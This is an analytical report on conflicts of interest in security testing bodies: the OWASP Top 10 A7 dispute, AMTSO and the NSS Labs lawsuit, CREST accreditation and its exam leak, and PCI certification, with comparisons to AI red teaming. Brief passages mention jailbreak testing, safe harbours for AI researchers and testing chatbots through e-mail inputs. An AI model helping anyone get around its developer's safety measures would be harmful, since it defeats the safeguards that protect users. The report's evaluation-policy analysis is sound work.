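juerkkil gave the example of a website made of fixed pages that accepts no input. A firewall would do nothing for its security, and would add another piece of software that could itself have flaws. Yet under a literal reading of A7 the site would have one of the ten worst risks on the web.

Contrast soon used the new category in its marketing. In one paragraph of Contrast Security's *Two New Vulnerabilities added to the OWASP Top 10*, Williams called A7 a "new requirement", dismissed WAFs as ineffective and recommended Contrast Protect. The draft had listed WAFs as a suitable defence. Williams also recommended Contrast's products for the other new category, Underprotected APIs. In the talk *OWASP Top 10 2017*, which used material from the list's next leader, Johansson (2018) recalled critics' complaint that both additions "boiled down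 to 'failure to buy a tool'".

### The argument for detecting attacks

Some practitioners supported the idea behind A7. raesene pointed out that almost every application already has a defence of this kind, because it locks an account after several wrong passwords. Applications could do much more. A user who enters computer code as a first name is almost certainly an attacker, and so is one who submits a value that was not among the five options in a menu. The application can easily detect the second case by checking the value against the options it offered. raesene did not think A7 required anyone to buy a WAF or RASP, and compared it to the industry's push for two-factor login, which nobody had dismissed as a sales pitch for login tokens.

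Miessler (2017), who had led several OWASP projects, loved the category but disliked its name, and wanted OWASP to remove promotion of particular companies and products from the draft. Caissy (2017), a penetration tester, asked in *OWASP Top 10* who was choosing the categories, but preferred the draft to the 2013 list because it matched the results of Caissy's tests.

Williams (2017), in *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, argued that the list had always included problems the industry was neglecting. The 2013 edition had added the use of software components with known vulnerabilities, and critics had accused Aspect of profiting from that edition too. An OWASP wiki page, *Issues Concerning The OWASP Top Ten 2013*, mentions several members' complaints against Aspect, though the page is labeled as one person's opinion. Notes from OWASP's June 2017 summit cite an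 analysis that linked outdated components to 24% of data breaches. If that figure is roughly right, the 2013 addition was a good one, even if Aspect profited from it.

Williams also claimed that Contrast gained far more from older categories such as SQL injection. This may be true of its total sales, but years of data supported those categories, and they would have stayed on the list without Williams. A7 depended much more on the authors' judgment, where a commercial interest matters most.

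Other vendors besides Contrast would have gained from A7, since more than 20 sold RASP by Williams's count. One of them, Waratek, asked OWASP to remove A7 even though it expected it could benefit. Waratek argued that the lack of a product is not a vulnerability, and that vendors should supply data but not lead a project whose decisions appear to benefit them. Opposing a rival's category was good publicity for Waratek, but it also meant giving up a possible source of sales. Its statement is evidence against the idea that RASP vendors as a group were behind A7.

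### Replacing the draft and its authors

In May 2017 the employee who oversaw OWASP's projects called the draft the most open to date and reported no violation of the rules (OWASP, 2017). OWASP had publicly requested data a year earlier, and it published what it received. But its rules did not yet require a project's leaders to come from different firms.

The pressure continued, and CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* (2017) mentions accusations of corruption and nepotism made on Twitter. According to OWASP's release announcement (2017), Williams and Wichers handed the project to Andrew van der Stock, a longtime volunteer, in late May. Van der Stock brought in Neil Smithline, Torsten Gigler and Brian Glas as co-leaders.

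OWASP's summit notes (2017) record no vote to reject the draft. Participants agreed to collect more data and to let the community choose up to two forward-looking categories. They also agreed to ask OWASP's board to require each flagship project to have at least two leaders from two different firms.

In August OWASP (2017) set out the new method, under which eight categories would come from vulnerability data and two from a survey in which practitioners ranked their top four from a list of candidates. The new leaders also wanted developers to be able to deal with every category without paid tools or services. This change addressed the commercial objection to A7 most directly.

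The final list came out in November, about seven months after the draft.

| | April draft | Final list |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in the data | More than 50,000 | More than 114,000 |
| Datasets analysed | 11 | 23, from over 40 contributors |
| Practitioner survey | None | More than 500 responses |
| New categories | Insufficient Attack Protection; Underprotected APIs | XML External Entities, from the data; Insecure Deserialization and Insufficient Logging and Monitoring, from the survey |

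The other seven categories, which also came from the data, were injection, broken authentication, sensitive data exposure, broken access control, security misconfiguration, cross-site scripting and components with known vulnerabilities. The new leaders covered APIs throughout the list instead of giving them their own category.

OWASP also changed how it counted, as Glas describes in Contrast Security's *Behind-the-Scenes Observations on the 2021 OWASP Top Ten* (2021). The earlier method measured how often a flaw occurred, while the new one measured the share of applications that had it at least once. Suppose a scanner finds one flaw 500 times in a single application, and human testers find another flaw once in each of ten applications. The scanner's flaw looks 50 times as common under the old method and a tenth as common under the new one. The change therefore reduced the advantage of flaws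 that automated tools find easily. Glas had no role in the project when the draft came out, but was invited to join after analysing its public data and blogging about the results.

The new leaders still used a good deal of judgment. In October van der Stock told CyberScoop that failure to protect personal information had easily won the survey, with access control second and deserialization a close third. Insecure deserialization means rebuilding program objects from data that an attacker may have tampered with. Access control had already qualified through the data. The final list put personal information under sensitive data exposure, which had also already qualified, and logging took the second survey place. OWASP explained that it had passed over popular answers that the data had already put on the list. This seems reasonable, but it means that the survey result alone did not decide the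 two places. The leaders then ranked the ten risks in a meeting of about five hours, using strong data on how common each flaw was and their own best judgment of how easy it was to find and exploit.

### What survived, and what nobody could have protested against

Part of A7 survived in Insufficient Logging and Monitoring, which covers the detection of attacks. Williams and Wichers had listed the standard catalogue entry for insufficient logging among their references for A7. OWASP acknowledged that many people saw the new category as a missing control rather than a weakness, which was also a main objection to A7. As a test, it suggested asking the company whether it noticed the tester's attack and would have responded without prompting. The new category still creates some demand for products, since companies can buy logging tools too. But it does not call for automatic blocking, and it came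 from a survey of practitioners rather than from an author whose company sold the remedy.

A7 is close to good evidence of capture, but Williams's motive is uncertain. Williams had taught the idea for at least 15 years by 2017, and may well have believed in it before having anything to sell. The outcome is evidence against OWASP as a whole being captured, because a paying member lost the argument in public even though its co-founder had also helped found OWASP.

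The draft named its authors and the types of product that would satisfy A7, Contrast published a sales pitch under Williams's name, and anyone could download the data, so critics had plenty of evidence. They would have had much less if Williams had been one of many contributors with no employer listed, as in OWASP's later guide to AI red teaming. If a vendor persuades authors to leave out an awkward category before the first draft, critics may never find out.

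The data can also favour vendors without anyone lobbying. In 2017 OWASP asked for data on only 35 kinds of weakness, which limited what could fill eight of the ten places. Glas later wrote that a broader dataset would probably have put more vulnerability types on the list. For the 2021 edition OWASP asked about every weakness that contributors tracked, but 12 of the 13 contributors were application security companies, which can report only what their tools and testers look for. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into contacting another system, was underrepresented in their data, possibly because testing had lagged behind. It made the list because practitioners raised it in the survey. None of this suggests that the companies manipulated their figures.

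The rule on leaders limits the power of any single firm, but leaders can still have ties to vendors. Van der Stock was a consultant at Synopsys, which contributed data in 2017. By 2021 Glas was co-leading the list while advising Contrast Labs part-time, as the biography on Contrast's site disclosed. Experts without such ties may be hard to find in a small field.

A7 is also a single case that people noticed. It cannot show how many quieter attempts at influence succeeded, because those would not have caused a dispute. OWASP now develops the Top 10 on GitHub, where anyone can see who suggested each change and how the project's leaders handled it. Readers would quickly notice another A7 there, but they would not see a suggestion that a vendor made by phone.

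## AMTSO and NSS Labs: security vendors write the rules for testing their products

The dispute over A7 was about a product that a vendor hoped to sell. Antivirus companies have a more direct interest in antivirus testing standards because labs test their products. AI developers are in much the same position when their industry bodies help define tests of AI models. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), formed in 2008, brings antivirus vendors and test labs together to agree on rules. In 2018 one of those labs, NSS Labs, sued AMTSO and three vendors.

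### Arguments over antivirus tests

In a simple antivirus test, a lab collects malicious files, runs each product against them and publishes the share each one caught. The score depends heavily on which files the lab collects. If most of them came from one vendor, that vendor's product will probably do well. If some files are too damaged to run, a product that rightly ignores them loses marks. eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step* quotes Dave Marcus of McAfee's research lab on sample selection: "That probably causes more problems in testing than almost anything else."

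A lab could avoid stale collections by making its own malware, but this was also controversial. In 2006 the American magazine *Consumer Reports* had about 5,500 new variants of known viruses created to test antivirus software, and antivirus companies objected. The test measured something that matters, because customers do face malware that no vendor has seen before. But malware made by a lab may behave differently from malware written by criminals.

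Testing methods also lagged behind the products. Vendors were adding behavioural detection, which watches what a program does instead of comparing it with known malware. eWeek reported that testers had long left this feature out of antivirus tests because it was costly and complex to test, so a product that relied on it could look worse than it was.

NSS Labs sold reports on competing products to readers who included the vendors of those products, and it ran private tests for individual vendors under non-disclosure agreements. Vendors paid for the private tests, which gave NSS Labs a reason to be lenient, and a vendor with a bad public score might suspect that becoming a client would have helped. In *Standards Come to Anti-malware Testing*, Seltzer (2008) complained that computer product testing had been "as much art as science" and welcomed AMTSO's first guidelines.

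### Who pays and who votes

AMTSO is a mutual benefit corporation, a Californian legal form for non-profits that serve their members. *Amended and Restated Bylaws of Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, Inc* (2023) lists better testing and "the Members' common business interest" among AMTSO's purposes. AMTSO has more than 60 members and invites academics, journalists, regulators and corporate buyers to join, as well as vendors and labs.

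Under AMTSO's *Membership Agreement* (2025), annual fees for companies rise with revenue, from $1,000 for those below $1 million to $15,000 for those with $100 million or more. Companies in the lowest bracket pay $500 for the first two years, and universities and non-governmental organisations pay $1,500. Each organisation has one vote regardless of its fee, and individual members have none. Vendors had the upper hand because of their number. When NSS Labs sued, they outnumbered testers both in AMTSO and in the market, according to *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, a summary of the case by the law firm Schwabe.

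The bylaws now limit that advantage. To approve a testing standard, AMTSO needs the support of half the testers who vote and half the non-testers who vote, so a majority of either group can block it. Each group also elects four of the eight directors.

At least part of this system took shape during the lawsuit. On 3 June 2019, four days after the court heard arguments, AMTSO's board adopted the policy for sorting members into the two groups. AMTSO's *Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization Policy Regarding Classes of Member* (2023) states that the aim is "a balance of interest" among members. Balance was one of the points in dispute, so the suit may well have prompted the change.

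The bylaws define a tester as an organisation that earns more than half its revenue from anti-malware tests or reports. But members choose their own group, and one below that threshold can still register as a tester if it gives a written reason, which AMTSO publishes. A bigger weakness is that everyone else counts as a non-tester, so the people who rely on test results have no voting group of their own. A bank that joined because it buys antivirus software would vote in the same group as the companies that sell it, and they would probably outvote it.

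### The testing protocol, step by step

AMTSO's members approved draft standards in May 2017, as Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* reported, and adopted the Standard itself a year later. Unlike OWASP's guide to AI red teaming, AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) lists the employers of the people who worked on it. Of the 15 working group members, ten came from security vendors, including Symantec, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, and two came from test labs. NSS Labs had a representative on the group for an earlier version.

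The Standard mainly covers what labs and vendors must tell each other. It leaves the choice of malware and the scoring to the lab, and AMTSO states that it does not assure the accuracy of results.

AMTSO's Standard requires a lab to write a test plan, with its methods and a schedule, and to notify every vendor whose product it might test between two months and five business days before the test. The lab can notify vendors directly or post the notice on AMTSO's website, which counts even if a vendor never reads it. Notice gives a vendor time to point out that the lab has an outdated version or the wrong settings, and also time to prepare for the test. The Standard uses the term "golden sample" for a version built to do well in a test and never given to ordinary customers. A lab can avoid golden samples by buying its copy from a shop, but the vendor could still send all its customers an update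 aimed at the test.

**Disclosure of method.** AMTSO wants labs to disclose where their samples came from, how they selected them and whether anyone had access to them beforehand. This addresses the oldest complaint about antivirus tests, that a lab could secretly use files from one of the competing vendors. Readers also benefit because AMTSO publishes the test plan by the time the results come out. But a vendor that learns the source of the samples before the test may be able to get the same files and add them to its product's list of known threats.

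Vendors may comment on the test plan beforehand and on the results afterwards, and AMTSO posts their comments. The lab may also offer a dispute process, in which vendors examine the evidence for their scores. This is probably how a lab would find out that it had counted a harmless program as malware. But vendors will look hardest for mistakes that hurt their own scores, so a company with enough staff to contest every miss could outscore an equally good rival. Answering those challenges also takes a small lab's time. The lab may test a product even if its vendor declines to take part.

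After a test, AMTSO reviews the data and the vendors' feedback and posts whether the lab met the Standard. Several vendors and the lab took part in an early review that AMTSO describes. The reviewers objected to a ranking grid that marked an untested vendor with a red arrow. The objection seems fair, since a reader could easily think the vendor had failed.

The listing works like a certification mark for tests. To get it, a lab must notify vendors before testing, however accurate its results are, and an easy test can still qualify. Buyers who take the listing as a sign of accuracy would therefore sometimes trust an easy test over a more accurate one.

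### The boycott allegation

Before the AMTSO suit, CrowdStrike had gone to court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a report on CrowdStrike's product, arguing that the testing was faulty and that publication would misuse trade secrets. A judge refused to block the report, and NSS Labs published it, according to Global Legal Post's *Cybersecurity firms in antitrust spat over product testing practices*.

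On 18 September 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* sets out the company's allegations. NSS Labs alleged that vendors met at a San Francisco conference in February 2017 and agreed to have AMTSO adopt a testing standard, then refuse to deal with any lab that did not follow it. Antitrust lawyers call such an agreement a group boycott. It can be illegal even though each company may normally choose its own suppliers.

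NSS Labs' most specific allegation was that on 19 May 2018 Mark Kennedy of Symantec, who was also on the working group, e-mailed AMTSO's members to say that Symantec would use the Standard for every private test it commissioned and would not deal with labs that rejected it. NSS Labs alleged that other vendors announced the same policy two days later at an AMTSO meeting in Portland. The agenda for a June meeting included "Driving Adoption: Companies Requiring AMTSO Standards." NSS Labs also alleged that vendors had threatened to withhold business from testers that voted against the Standard, according to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*.

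The defendants answered the suit differently. ESET had voted against the Standard and had no one on the working group. At the hearing, NSS Labs's lawyer replied that ESET had wanted something stricter, but NSS Labs had not alleged this in its complaint. AMTSO argued that it had only held a vote on a voluntary document and could not boycott labs because it hired none. Symantec argued that NSS Labs had failed to show harm to competition, and did not contest the conspiracy allegations at this stage.

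AMTSO also relied on a 2004 law that protects standards bodies from per se claims, in which the court treats conduct as illegal without asking how it affected the market. In other cases the court applies the "rule of reason", and the plaintiff must prove that the conduct harmed competition.

On 26 June 2019 the U.S. Justice Department addressed this point in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019). The law covers only bodies whose procedures ensure a balance of interests, and AMTSO had admitted that vendors outnumbered testers. The department argued that AMTSO should have to prove that it qualified. It warned that even a rule requiring 70% of votes could fail to produce consensus if one group held most of the votes. It did not argue that AMTSO had taken part in a boycott.

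Baron and Larouche (2019), in *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development*, agreed that a body must show balance to get the protection, but thought the department defined balance too narrowly. They traced the idea to 1898, when an international association for testing materials decided to divide its committees almost equally between producers and consumers. Consortia became popular from the 1980s partly because firms wanted something simpler. Baron and Larouche found that none of the standards written into US federal regulations came from an organisation with "consortium" in its name.

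### A dismissal that settled little

On 13 August 2019 Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed every claim but allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint. The per se claims failed mainly because the Standard's foreword gave a plausible reason for having it, which was that communication makes tests fairer. Judge Freeman could take this reason from the document NSS Labs was attacking because a plausible benefit to competition is enough to rule out per se treatment, even before it is proved.

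The other claims failed for lack of detail. The complaint did not properly define the markets or show how much power the defendants had in them. The judge could not tell whether Symantec and ESET made up 1% or 100% of NSS Labs's potential customers among vendors. The Standard was also voluntary, and NSS Labs was still testing products without advance notice. The judge thought there might be factual questions about whether the 2004 law covered AMTSO, and left them undecided.

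NSS Labs filed an amended complaint on 31 August, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss that too. Before the judge could rule, NSS Labs dropped the case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. In its announcement, NSS Labs (2019) still claimed to have found evidence that vendors had conspired to avoid independent tests. AMTSO then asked for its legal fees, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request on a procedural point (*NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc.*, 2020). Under AMTSO's 2025 membership agreement, a member that sues AMTSO for damages without first trying talks and mediation must pay AMTSO's legal costs.

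No court decided whether vendors had captured AMTSO. Judge Freeman ruled on whether the first complaint contained enough facts, without hearing evidence about what the vendors had agreed. The documents do show that employees of the tested companies held two-thirds of the seats on the 2019 working group, and that vendors had enough votes to adopt the original Standard over the labs' objections. ESET's vote against it suggests that the vendors were not entirely united.

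The vendors' complaints about bad tests also had some merit, even when the lab was independent. TechTarget reported that NSS Labs, in settling with CrowdStrike, admitted its results were incomplete, retracted them and apologised. NSS Labs closed in October 2020, citing the pandemic.

A lab could answer the question that the lawsuit left open by testing the same products twice with comparable malware, once with the notice that AMTSO requires and once without. If scores fell sharply in the unannounced test, notice would be helping vendors prepare for tests more than it helped customers. Similar scores would undercut NSS Labs's main objection.

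### Licence terms and outside testing of AI

NSS Labs also alleged that the vendors had agreed to use licence terms that forbade comparative tests and stopped customers from lending their copies to a lab. This could have been the strongest part of the case. If a licence forbids testing without the vendor's consent, and the vendor consents only when a lab follows the Standard, the Standard is no longer voluntary in practice. But the complaint gave no specific facts showing that such terms had kept NSS Labs away from Symantec's or ESET's products, and the Standard did not deal with licences.

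Such clauses did exist in the industry. In 2003 a New York court barred Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software at the time, from using a clause that prohibited customers from publishing reviews without its consent.

AI developers' terms usually restrict how people use a model more than what they may publish about it. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025, for example, prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures, which is what a jailbreak test tries to do. A developer can also enforce its terms more easily than an antivirus company can, because most leading models run on their developers' own servers. The developer can see a tester's prompts and close the account, even if the tester bought access anonymously. The image generator Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen, who had used it to produce near-copies of film stills.

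*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, developers would not suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) returned to the idea and also called for standard reports of AI flaws and a shared system for sending them to every developer affected. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a model safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it.

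These protections are still voluntary, and a developer that decides who counts as acting in good faith could leave out its harshest critics. The 2024 proposal suggested avoiding this by letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers. If a safe harbour required researchers to submit test plans in advance, as AMTSO's Standard does, developers could add filters for those attacks before the test began. Requiring researchers to report serious flaws privately before publishing them would protect users without giving developers that chance.

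## CREST: a membership body accredits penetration testing firms

Unlike AMTSO, which judges individual tests, CREST judges testers. It is a non-profit that began in Britain in 2006, and it examines individuals and accredits penetration testing firms. Those firms fund it and elect its councils.

Buyers want this kind of help. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) draws on interviews with 54 people in and around the testing industry, nearly all of them in Britain. One client complained that it "almost feels like you need to be an expert yourself" to hire one.

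### Who runs CREST and who pays

CREST is a company limited by guarantee, and its member firms elect a council in each of five regions. The chairs of those councils sit on an International Council with senior CREST staff and the chairs of specialist groups. The Journal of Cyber Policy press text *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation* puts the number of accredited members at nearly 500 and describes CREST as "representing the global cybersecurity industry", so CREST represents the same firms that it assesses.

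According to CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures*, a firm with revenue below £1 million pays £1,500 to apply for penetration testing accreditation, £1,500 to join and at least £7,500 a year. CREST keeps the application fee whatever it decides but collects the rest only if it approves the firm, so it loses at least £9,000 in first-year income by rejecting one. It loses more by rejecting one of the largest firms, which pay £25,000 to join. The top subscription is £26,500 a year.

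Firms pay CREST to assess them. Unlike in most client-paid assessment, a rejected firm cannot apply to a more lenient assessor, because only CREST grants the CREST mark. CREST's own staff assess applications so that members do not judge their rivals, and in an older FAQ for applicants, CREST promised not to share their information with any council member.

### How firms and testers qualify

CREST groups its company requirements into four areas: operating procedures, personnel security and development, approach to testing, and data security. A firm must also have a complaints procedure that lets a dissatisfied client take a dispute to CREST.

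Firms applying for CREST membership choose their own evidence, so a sensible applicant will send its best work. CREST's *Membership FAQs* asks them to remove details that would identify clients, which would also make it hard for CREST to ask a client whether the test missed anything. CREST promises a review within six weeks. A firm that fails may resubmit once, and it can appeal to a committee whose members it has agreed to. Members renew every year by paying and confirming that they still comply, and CREST reassesses them periodically.

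CREST's examinations are separate from its accreditation of firms. Knowles and colleagues describe four levels, with CREST's estimates of the experience required: Practitioner (2,500 hours), Registered Tester (6,000 hours), Certified Tester (10,000 hours, in either infrastructure or web applications) and a top level for people who run or carry out red team exercises. Candidates take both practical and theory exams.

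A firm can be accredited without having staff who hold these qualifications. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* says assessors may instead consider employees' skills, experience or other qualifications. This is fair to good testers who never sat a CREST exam, but a buyer who sees the firm's badge cannot assume that the person doing the test has passed one.

Members may advertise themselves as CREST-approved, and CREST says its website has sent them hundreds of potential sales leads. Public bodies and financial regulators have made that approval much more valuable than these marketing benefits alone would.

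### CBEST and the value of the mark

By 2016 the British government required penetration testers working on its systems under its CHECK scheme to hold security clearance and a qualification from CREST or one of two smaller bodies. CREST's position is stronger in finance, where the Bank of England and the other financial regulators have since 2014 used CBEST, a scheme in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular institution.

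The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out the process. Suppose the regulators ask a large bank to undergo an assessment:

1. The bank picks a small control group, and nobody else on its staff may know about the exercise. The group proposes a scope that represents the bank's important business services.
2. The bank hires two independent providers, one for threat intelligence and one for penetration testing. Both must hold CBEST accreditation, and CREST is the accreditation body.
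3. The intelligence provider works out who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, then writes attack scenarios.
4. The testers carry out the scenarios and assess how well the bank detects and responds to them.
5. The bank gives the regulator the results, normally unredacted, and draws up a plan for repairs. The regulator supervises the repairs and later publishes lessons for the whole sector.

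A red team cannot do this work without accreditation from a body run by its competitors, however skilled it is. The regulators get a pool of vetted testers without having to vet each firm themselves.

The bank still chooses and pays its testers, but the regulator oversees the whole exercise, sees the findings and debriefs both providers. A lenient tester would have to convince a specialist who has seen many other reports that a weak one was adequate.

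Clients have more control over the scope under CHECK. Several public-sector clients told Knowles and colleagues that their peers deliberately kept tests narrow because they faced penalties under the scheme for problems the testers found. Two testing firms had heard the same. These accounts are secondhand, but the incentive is obvious, and accrediting the tester doesn't remove it. An accredited firm can still do honest, careful work on a scope that leaves out the weakest system.

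CREST's *The Script Bulletin* (2021) lists other regulators' schemes that CREST was engaging with, including those for telecoms, aviation and central government, but being listed does not show that a scheme requires CREST's mark.

### The exam leak of 2020

In August 2020 someone posted hundreds of files to GitHub and Dropbox, some with the branding of NCC Group, a large British security firm and CREST member. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, the files included a folder marked "cheatsheets" and multiple-choice questions from CREST exams with the answers. One note described a "clone of the app exam so u can pass 1st time". NCC Group said the files were a mixture of old training material and content that was unrelated to the company or wrongly attributed to it. CREST said the small amount of exam material was out of date.

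Mark Turner, the chair of CREST's British arm, was a director at NCC Group. He stood aside from the investigation, but the connection was embarrassing enough to feature in a satirical prize nomination, the Pwnie Awards' *The 2020 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2020).

CREST appointed an investigator with no previous ties to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* (Muncaster, 2021) reports that the investigator reviewed about 400 files, found 25 of concern and interviewed 22 people in confidence. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, also investigated. A panel of CREST executive members elected by other member firms then considered the investigator's report and made recommendations.

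CREST announced in August 2021 that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their confidentiality agreements. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and someone else had written notes based on them, but nobody established who had posted the files. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer, but found no evidence that the company had known about or approved of the breaches. It also saw no anomalies suggesting that candidates had gained an advantage, according to PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* (2021).

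The breaches did not meet CREST's threshold for expulsion. CREST instead imposed new security and process requirements, which NCC Group (2021) accepted in full. CREST also promised clearer guidance on exam training and began requiring member firms to make declarations about their training material.

The finding that nobody gained an advantage is weaker than it sounds. If most of NCC Group's candidates were good enough to pass without help, a few who passed only with help would barely change the firm's results. The investigation also began with a leak from one company, so similar notes at another firm would have stayed hidden unless somebody leaked them too.

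Critics objected to the secrecy as well as the outcome. CREST published a report with its final statement, but Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021) complained that CREST had refused to release the investigator's report, citing how the evidence was gathered. The nomination also mocked the departure of CREST's president, Ian Glover, which he had announced in June and said was long planned. Brian Honan, a security consultant, told Muncaster that the industry lacked accountability for certification bodies as well as for individuals and companies. The training company SANS Institute suggested that outside boards accredit and audit such bodies.

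The panel had mixed incentives that a panel from outside the industry would not have had. Its members worked for NCC Group's competitors, which might have won business if CREST had expelled NCC Group. But any firm that employed CREST-certified testers stood to benefit from a finding that the exams were still sound.

Glover defended CREST's impartiality by pointing out that all members paid the same fee regardless of size, a rule CREST had adopted to avoid conflicts of interest. CREST has since dropped that rule. Its highest annual subscription is now three and a half times its lowest, so losing a large member could cost it much more than losing a small one.

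CREST's governance changed the following year. CREST (2023) reported that nine of the 11 members of its new International Council had not served on its top council before, and that it had begun rotating its pool of penetration testing assessors. Rotation should make it harder for a firm to learn a particular assessor's habits.

### Flaws that testers miss

CREST's accreditation assesses a firm's staff, processes and paperwork. These matter to clients because, for example, a firm with poor data security could lose a list of ways to break into a client's network. But clients also want to know how many flaws a firm is likely to miss, and the accreditation does not measure that.

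Suppose an application has twenty serious flaws and an accredited firm reports eight. The client receives a professional report and cannot know about the other twelve until an attacker or another tester finds them, so it has no reason to use CREST's complaints procedure.

In 2016 Knowles and colleagues found no empirical research on how effective penetration testing was in practice, let alone a comparison of accredited and unaccredited firms. CREST's current page on its standards lists their benefits without citing such a comparison. A study comparing them would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could plant known flaws in an application, hire both kinds of firm to test it for the same number of days, and count the flaws each found. If accredited firms found more, buyers would have good reason to rely on accreditation when choosing a firm, even if CREST had only attracted firms that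 were already better. To show that accreditation improves firms, researchers would have to test them before and after they joined.

The interviews, the next best evidence, mostly favour CREST. The prevailing view was that CREST, CHECK and similar schemes had made testing firms more professional, partly by encouraging them to adopt formal standards for managing security and quality. But 18 of the 32 testers interviewed worked for CREST members and so had an interest in the mark's reputation.

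Other answers suggest that clients can infer little from the mark about the test they will get. Some clients could not tell providers apart even when the providers had CREST or CHECK approval. Both schemes review a firm's written methodology before admitting it, but testers who were asked about theirs gave answers such as "Whatever's available" and "A combination of everybody's". Some firms exploited the flaws they found only if the client asked, while others did so without being asked. Knowles and colleagues point out that flexible methods do not prove poor coverage, and a good tester will adapt to the system. But a buyer who compares two accredited firms on price may be comparing very different tests.

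### The AI Charter and the AI standards

In 2026 CREST issued a charter and two sets of standards on AI. The charter and the first set concern security firms' own use of AI, for example to scan a client's network or draft a report. Only the second set covers the testing of AI systems.

| | Launched | What it covers | Does CREST assess the firm? | Does it cover testing of AI systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
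| AI Charter | June 2026 | Responsible use of AI by security firms | No | No |
| AI-Enabled Penetration Testing and related company requirements | 28 July 2026 | Use of AI by security firms, especially in penetration tests | Yes, if the firm applies | No |
| Security Testing of AI | August 2026 | A firm's ability to test generative AI systems | Yes, if the firm applies | Yes |

CREST launched its AI Charter on 12 June with about 60 signatories, according to *60+ cybersecurity organisations become founding signatories of the CREST AI Charter* (Simpson, 2026). *New AI Security Charter Backed by Over 70 Cyber Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reported that there were 73 by 9 July. NCC Group was among the founders. The charter's nine principles include telling clients when a firm uses AI, keeping records that an auditor can check, and disclosing whether clients' data will train a model. Qualified staff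 must have the final say over what AI tools do.

Signing the charter commits a firm to very little. In CREST's published wording, signatories agree to "publicly support" the principles by recognising them as a practical foundation and helping to shape trusted services. CREST told Poireault that its model was self-regulation and that it hoped the charter would make "regulation less necessary and the compliance burden lighter". But nobody checks whether signatories keep their promise, so the charter is a poor reason to regulate less. Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, seemed to recognise this when he called it "absolutely critical" to move quickly to standards that assessors could check.

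The July standards were the first of these. They are optional, and an existing member pays £500 to apply for the penetration testing supplement. Unlike the charter, they are subject to CREST's complaints and disciplinary processes (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). Simpson (2026) reported that more than 50 members had started the process by launch day. CREST also offered the first firms to gain accreditation a chance to "help shape the future evolution of AI assurance", which gives accredited firms a say in later requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* named the first ten firms to receive it.

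The August standard is the one that matters for AI red teaming. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) describes an assessment of a provider's expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. Under the standard, an AI system includes the model, the documents it retrieves, its memory, the tools it can use and any software that acts on its answers. A firm that met the standard should therefore know to test the retailer's chatbot through its e-mails as well as its chat window. Buyers who use OWASP's criteria for choosing vendors have to question a firm themselves, whereas CREST does some of that checking for them.

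People from member firms help write these standards. King (2025), in *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard*, credits Tim Reed, a director at the testing firm Sentrium, with working closely on CREST's main penetration testing standard. Firms must meet that standard before they can gain the AI testing accreditation. In August 2026 Reed praised the AI standards and said Sentrium intended to seek accreditation. If Sentrium applies, CREST will judge it partly by requirements that Reed helped write.

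Applying for the AI testing supplement costs £500 on top of the usual fees. That probably covers having someone read a firm's documents, but not watch its testers at work. The retailer could still hire an accredited firm and pay for only two days of typing into the chat window. CREST could learn more by giving every applicant a copy of the same chatbot with a few hidden weaknesses. It could then publish how many the accredited firms found.

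## Payment cards: the PCI standard, certified terminals and approved scanners

The payment card industry uses the kind of test that CREST lacks. A company's scanner must pass an evaluation on a test system before the company can scan merchants' websites as an approved vendor. Two groups of researchers have also tested how reliable the industry's approvals are, one by attacking approved card terminals and the other by buying scans of a deliberately flawed online shop.

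Five card brands (Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB) created the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006. The council writes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data. The standard has 12 main requirements, including rules on firewalls, encryption and access to data. The council also approves assessors and scanning vendors, but it leaves enforcement to the card brands, which work through banks. A shop needs an account with an acquiring bank to take cards, and the bank asks it for proof of compliance.

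Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, describe the forms this proof can take:

- In a self-assessment questionnaire, the merchant answers multiple-choice questions about its own security.
- In a scan, an approved vendor's software probes the merchant's systems over the internet every quarter.
- In an audit, a qualified assessor visits, inspects the systems and interviews staff.

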